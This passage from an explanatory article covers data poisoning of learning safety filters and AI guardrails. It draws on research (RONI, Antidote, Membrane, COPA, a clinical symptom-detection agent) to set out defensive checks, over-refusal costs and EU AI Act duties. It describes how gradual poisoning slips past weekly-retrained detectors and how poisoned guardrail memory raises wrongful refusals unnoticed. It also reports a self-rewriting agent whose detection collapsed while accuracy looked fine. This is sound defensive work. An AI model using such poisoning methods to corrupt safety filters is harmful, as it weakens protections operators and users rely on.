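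Each poisoned message made the filter misclassify an average of at least 6.8 more legitimate test messages, compared with at most 4.4 for each ordinary spam message. Setting a limit between those figures rejected every poisoned message and no ordinary spam, although the experiment was small, with 120 ordinary spam messages.

RONI didn't work against poisoning aimed at a particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. It measures damage only on mail that has already arrived, and the damage from this kind of poisoning may not appear there.

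### Slow poisoning of a network monitor

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies a detector that learns what normal traffic in a large network looks like and flags deviations. Huang and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, report that the detector normally missed about 4% of simulated attacks that flood a network with traffic. It missed 28% after being poisoned with misleading traffic that raised the average volume on the network's links by 10%.

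Poisoning spread over several weeks was harder to notice. Each week, the detector retrained on the previous week's traffic after removing whatever it had flagged. A small enough change escaped removal and became part of what the detector treated as normal, so a slightly larger change could escape the next week. Anyone who compared each week's detector only with the previous week's could easily have missed the trend.

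The countermeasure replaced the detector's measure of spread with the median absolute deviation, which extreme values barely affect. This is the median distance of the values from their median. For the values 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the standard deviation is 1.4 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If the last value changes from 14 to 100, the standard deviation rises to 35, but the median absolute deviation is still 1. Huang and colleagues report that the new method, combined with a more robust alarm threshold, substantially reduced the influence of outliers.

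They also describe keeping all past data as a simpler protection. For one type of detector, the number of false examples needed to shift it then grows exponentially with the size of the shift. But the detector also adapts more and more slowly to genuine changes.

### When the protection blocks honest evidence

The first honest reports of a new threat can look like poisoned data because they are unusual and come from only a few people. In the example with five values, the 100 might have been a real change in traffic, and the robust measure would still have ignored it.

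Rejecting training examples can also make a filter misclassify more legitimate mail. Huang and colleagues trained a spam filter on 1,000 messages, and it correctly classified 98% of legitimate mail and 80% of spam. After RONI removed the messages it rejected, accuracy rose to 87% on spam but fell to 95% on legitimate mail.

For a new threat, the result depends on what is in the test sample. Suppose the chat service uses a defense like RONI, with a sample of 500 older attacks and 500 harmless requests. Ten of the harmless requests contain Base64, but none of the attacks do. After learning from one honest report of a Base64 attack, the guardrail blocks six of those ten requests. The test therefore shows six additional mistakes and no gain. If the defense allows at most five additional mistakes, it rejects the report.

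Now suppose the operator adds 20 Base64 attacks to the sample, and the same report leads the guardrail to block 12 more of them. Total mistakes fall by six, so the defense accepts the report. This kind of defense needs examples of a new threat in its sample before it can fairly evaluate evidence about that threat.

To measure the cost, the operator can run reports that reviewers have already confirmed through the defense on a test copy, and count the rejections:

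| Subject of the confirmed reports | Tested | Rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats known for over three months | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| Threats from the past month | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 250 | 38 | 15% |

The defense rejects most of the reports that the guardrail needs in order to adapt, even though the overall share is only 15%. At a 60% rejection rate, collecting 50 usable labels takes two and a half times as long. For Base64, that means about 17 days instead of seven. If an updated guardrail would block 150 more of these attacks a day, 1,500 more attacks get through during the ten-day delay.

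The operator can compare this with the damage the defense prevents by adding known false reports to the test copy and running it with and without the defense. If nobody has ever tried to poison the service, it's hard to know how much weight to give that benefit, but the comparison at least shows which settings have large drawbacks and prevent little damage.

### Storing harmful and harmless cases together

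*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail designed to learn to block new attacks without blocking everything that resembles them. Each entry in its memory contains the conditions for blocking one kind of attack and for allowing a similar but harmless request. For each incoming request, the system looks up the closest entries, a language model discards those that don't apply, and the guardrail uses the rest to help decide whether to block the request.

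The researchers tested Membrane on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents with harmless counterparts. With its memory frozen after a short training period, Membrane refused between 7% and 14% of the harmless tasks, depending on the type of attack it had trained on. Two other guardrails with memories refused between 28% and 53%. When the researchers removed the paired learning, Membrane's average refusal rate for harmless tasks rose from 6% to 26%. However, Membrane let through 53% of the harmful tasks that used persuasion.

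In another test, the researchers left one type of attack out of training, then let Membrane learn from a stream of those attacks and their harmless counterparts. Membrane decided whether to refuse each request before learning from it. The share of attacks that got through fell in all 12 streams, but refusals of harmless requests rose in 11 of them. For persuasion attacks on agents, the success rate fell from 74% to 35%, while refusals of harmless tasks rose from 5% to 17%.

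If the chat service's guardrail changed by the same amount on its 5,000 harmless Base64 requests, it would block about 850 a day instead of 255. That increase of nearly 600 would exceed the learning claim's limit of 500, even though the guardrail had learned to stop attacks.

Wrong labels weren't a big problem in this test. A language model from a different family reviewed each case without seeing the correct label. Using the correct labels instead changed the final score, which combines blocking attacks with allowing harmless requests, by at most 1.6 points on the chat-model benchmark. But every attack in the stream came with a harmless counterpart, which a live service would have to find or write.

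The researchers also poisoned the memory, at a rate of 20%, with false entries of two kinds:

| Situation | Harmless requests refused, after false "harmful" entries | Attacks let through, after false "harmless" entries |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Poisoning through feedback | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| Poisoning by direct access to the memory | 32.1% | 2.1% |
| Direct access, but unvetted entries get a tenth of the normal weight | 10.8% | 2.1% |

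Poisoning tripled wrongful refusals but hardly changed the number of successful attacks, so an operator who tracked only successful attacks would have missed the problem. Reducing the weight of unvetted entries solved it in this test, because the system then never retrieved the false ones. The system would presumably also ignore many honest entries until someone vetted them, so an operator who adopts this protection should set a deadline for vetting. Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who also knows the guardrail's instructions.

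### Forgetting old threats

*COPA* (Sood, Gungor and Rosing, 2026) tests whether a defense can keep learning without forgetting. It trains a language model itself, rather than a separate guardrail, to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text that a model reads. The model learns to resist nine kinds of injection, one after another. Each round of training mixes new examples with stored ones from earlier rounds, and favors the stored examples that the model currently handles worst.

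To measure forgetting, they use backward transfer:

backward transfer = average of (final defense rate − defense rate just after learning)

The average covers the eight earlier kinds of injection. If a model blocked 90% of one kind just after learning it and 80% at the end, that kind would enter the average as −0.10.

With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, backward transfer was +0.028, so the model resisted earlier injections slightly more often at the end than when it had first learned them. Across three models, it ranged from −0.052 to +0.028. Changing the training method had a much larger effect. With direct preference optimization, a common alternative, backward transfer fell to −0.231, an average loss of 23 percentage points.

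A model that never learned anything would have a backward transfer of exactly zero, better than one of the three models COPA trained, so the measure only makes sense alongside the defense rate. Because it is an average, it can also hide a serious loss. If the model got 9 points better on seven kinds of injection and 40 points worse on the eighth, backward transfer would still be about +0.03. Sood and colleagues checked that COPA didn't hurt the model's answers to science and general-knowledge questions, but they didn't test harmless requests that look like injections.

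### Small losses that add up

Sangfor's release rule compares each version only with the previous one, so six successive five-point drops could lower F1 on an earlier threat from 96 to 66.

That didn't happen in practice. F1 on the first new threat, attacks in classical Chinese, stayed between 95.2 and 96.7 through five later updates. This is most likely because Ming and colleagues start each version from the same base model and train it on all the examples they have kept, including those for old threats. But F1 on one public benchmark of general harmful content fell from 77.8 to 73.8 in one update, then recovered to 76.8 two updates later.

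The guardrail's score when it first passed the test for that threat is a good fixed baseline for every later version. The best score so far is a worse baseline because it rises through luck. Suppose a guardrail's true recall is always 90%, and the operator measures it every day on 200 fresh attacks. After 30 days, the best score will probably be around 94%. If the rule allows a five-point drop from that score, the unchanged guardrail will then fail more than a quarter of the time.

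### When accuracy rises as detection collapses

When attacks are rare, overall accuracy can stay high despite any of these failures. A release gate that checked only accuracy would even approve an update that stopped the chat service's guardrail from blocking anything.

Cagan, Fard and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital reported something similar in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (2026). They tested Pythia, which uses a language model to find symptoms in doctors' notes. After each round, Pythia analyzes its mistakes and rewrites its own instructions. The researchers gave it 200 notes to learn from and held back another 200 for testing.

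Only 3% of the notes, or about six in each set, mentioned "brain fog", the memory and concentration problems that can follow COVID-19. Over seven rounds, the share of these cases that Pythia found swung between 0% and 100%. In two rounds it found none, yet its accuracy was between 95% and 97%. F1 on the test notes fell from 25 after the first round to 9 after the seventh.

Pythia already had a safeguard against this. If a new set of instructions scored lower than the previous set on the learning notes, the system went back to the previous set and tried to improve that instead. The researchers then added an agent that redirected Pythia whenever it stopped improving. F1 for brain fog reached 47 on the learning notes but fell to zero on the test notes.

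It worked better to let all seven rounds finish and then choose the version with the best score on the learning notes. That version had an F1 of 25 on the test notes. Another version would have scored 44, but there were too few cases in the learning notes to identify it. When a test has only six positive cases, each one changes recall by 17 percentage points.

Cagan and colleagues used one small dataset from one hospital system, so their figures don't predict how a guardrail would behave. But the chat service's guardrail faces an even more extreme imbalance, since only 0.2% of requests are attacks. Its operator should set a minimum recall for each kind of threat and test it with at least a few hundred attacks of that kind.

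### Checks to keep running

The operator needs a test set of old threats that is never used for training. The operator should add new threats to the set and keep old ones even after attackers seem to have abandoned them. If the filter is tested daily on 20 threats, with a 5% false alarm rate for each, at least one test will fail by chance on about 64% of days. Retesting each failure on a second set of attacks, and acting only if the filter fails again, cuts this to about 5%.

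Like planted attacks, every threat in the set needs harmless look-alikes. For example, a person asking how to stop gambling uses many of the same words as one asking how to gamble illegally. When Sangfor's system trains its guardrail on a new category of harmful content, all the harmless examples it generates are about the same topic, so the guardrail can't succeed by blocking the whole topic. The operator should set a separate limit on wrongly blocked look-alikes, because they are too rare in ordinary traffic to change the overall false positive rate much.

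No single source should be able to change the filter much. If the chat service caps each user account at 5% of the labels in an update, one account can contribute two of the day's 42. Someone with ten accounts could still contribute 20, so the service should apply the cap to groups of accounts that share a payment method or an employer. Applying the same cap to the analysts would discard some of the best labels, and a customer who is the only target of a new attack may have good reason to send many reports. The service could send reports above the cap to a reviewer instead of deleting them.

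A few unusual labels can influence an update more than many ordinary ones, so counting labels doesn't measure influence directly. Engineers can instead train the update twice, with and without one source's labels, and compare the decisions. Suppose the full update changes 1,000 verdicts, and the one trained without a certain customer's two labels changes only 400. Those two labels are worth inspecting, unless two training runs on identical data differ just as much.

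Finally, the operator should rehearse a rollback. Suppose reviewers discover that someone has been sending false reports for 12 days. The last clean version is then 12 days out of date, and by the earlier measurements it would miss about 120 more attacks a day than a current one. It's worth restoring only if the poisoned version does more harm than that.

The restored version is also only temporary, because the next update will learn from the false reports again if they stay in storage. Engineers have to remove them, retrain on the honest feedback from those 12 days, and run the fixed tests before release. They can rehearse this by picking one harmless source at random, treating it as compromised, and timing how long it takes to remove its influence. Because poisoning can take weeks, the operator should keep old versions and their lists of feedback signals for at least several months.

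### What EU law requires of systems that keep learning

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers some of these risks for AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. They must also take suitable measures to address these "feedback loops", as the Act calls them. Where appropriate, developers also need measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

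The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 15 usually wouldn't cover an ordinary chat service's guardrail unless the guardrail were part of a high-risk system. The article sets no numerical limits for feedback loops or forgetting, so an operator has to choose them. It also doesn't require a system to keep learning. A high-risk system must perform consistently throughout its life, but the rule on feedback loops doesn't apply if the developers freeze the system at release.
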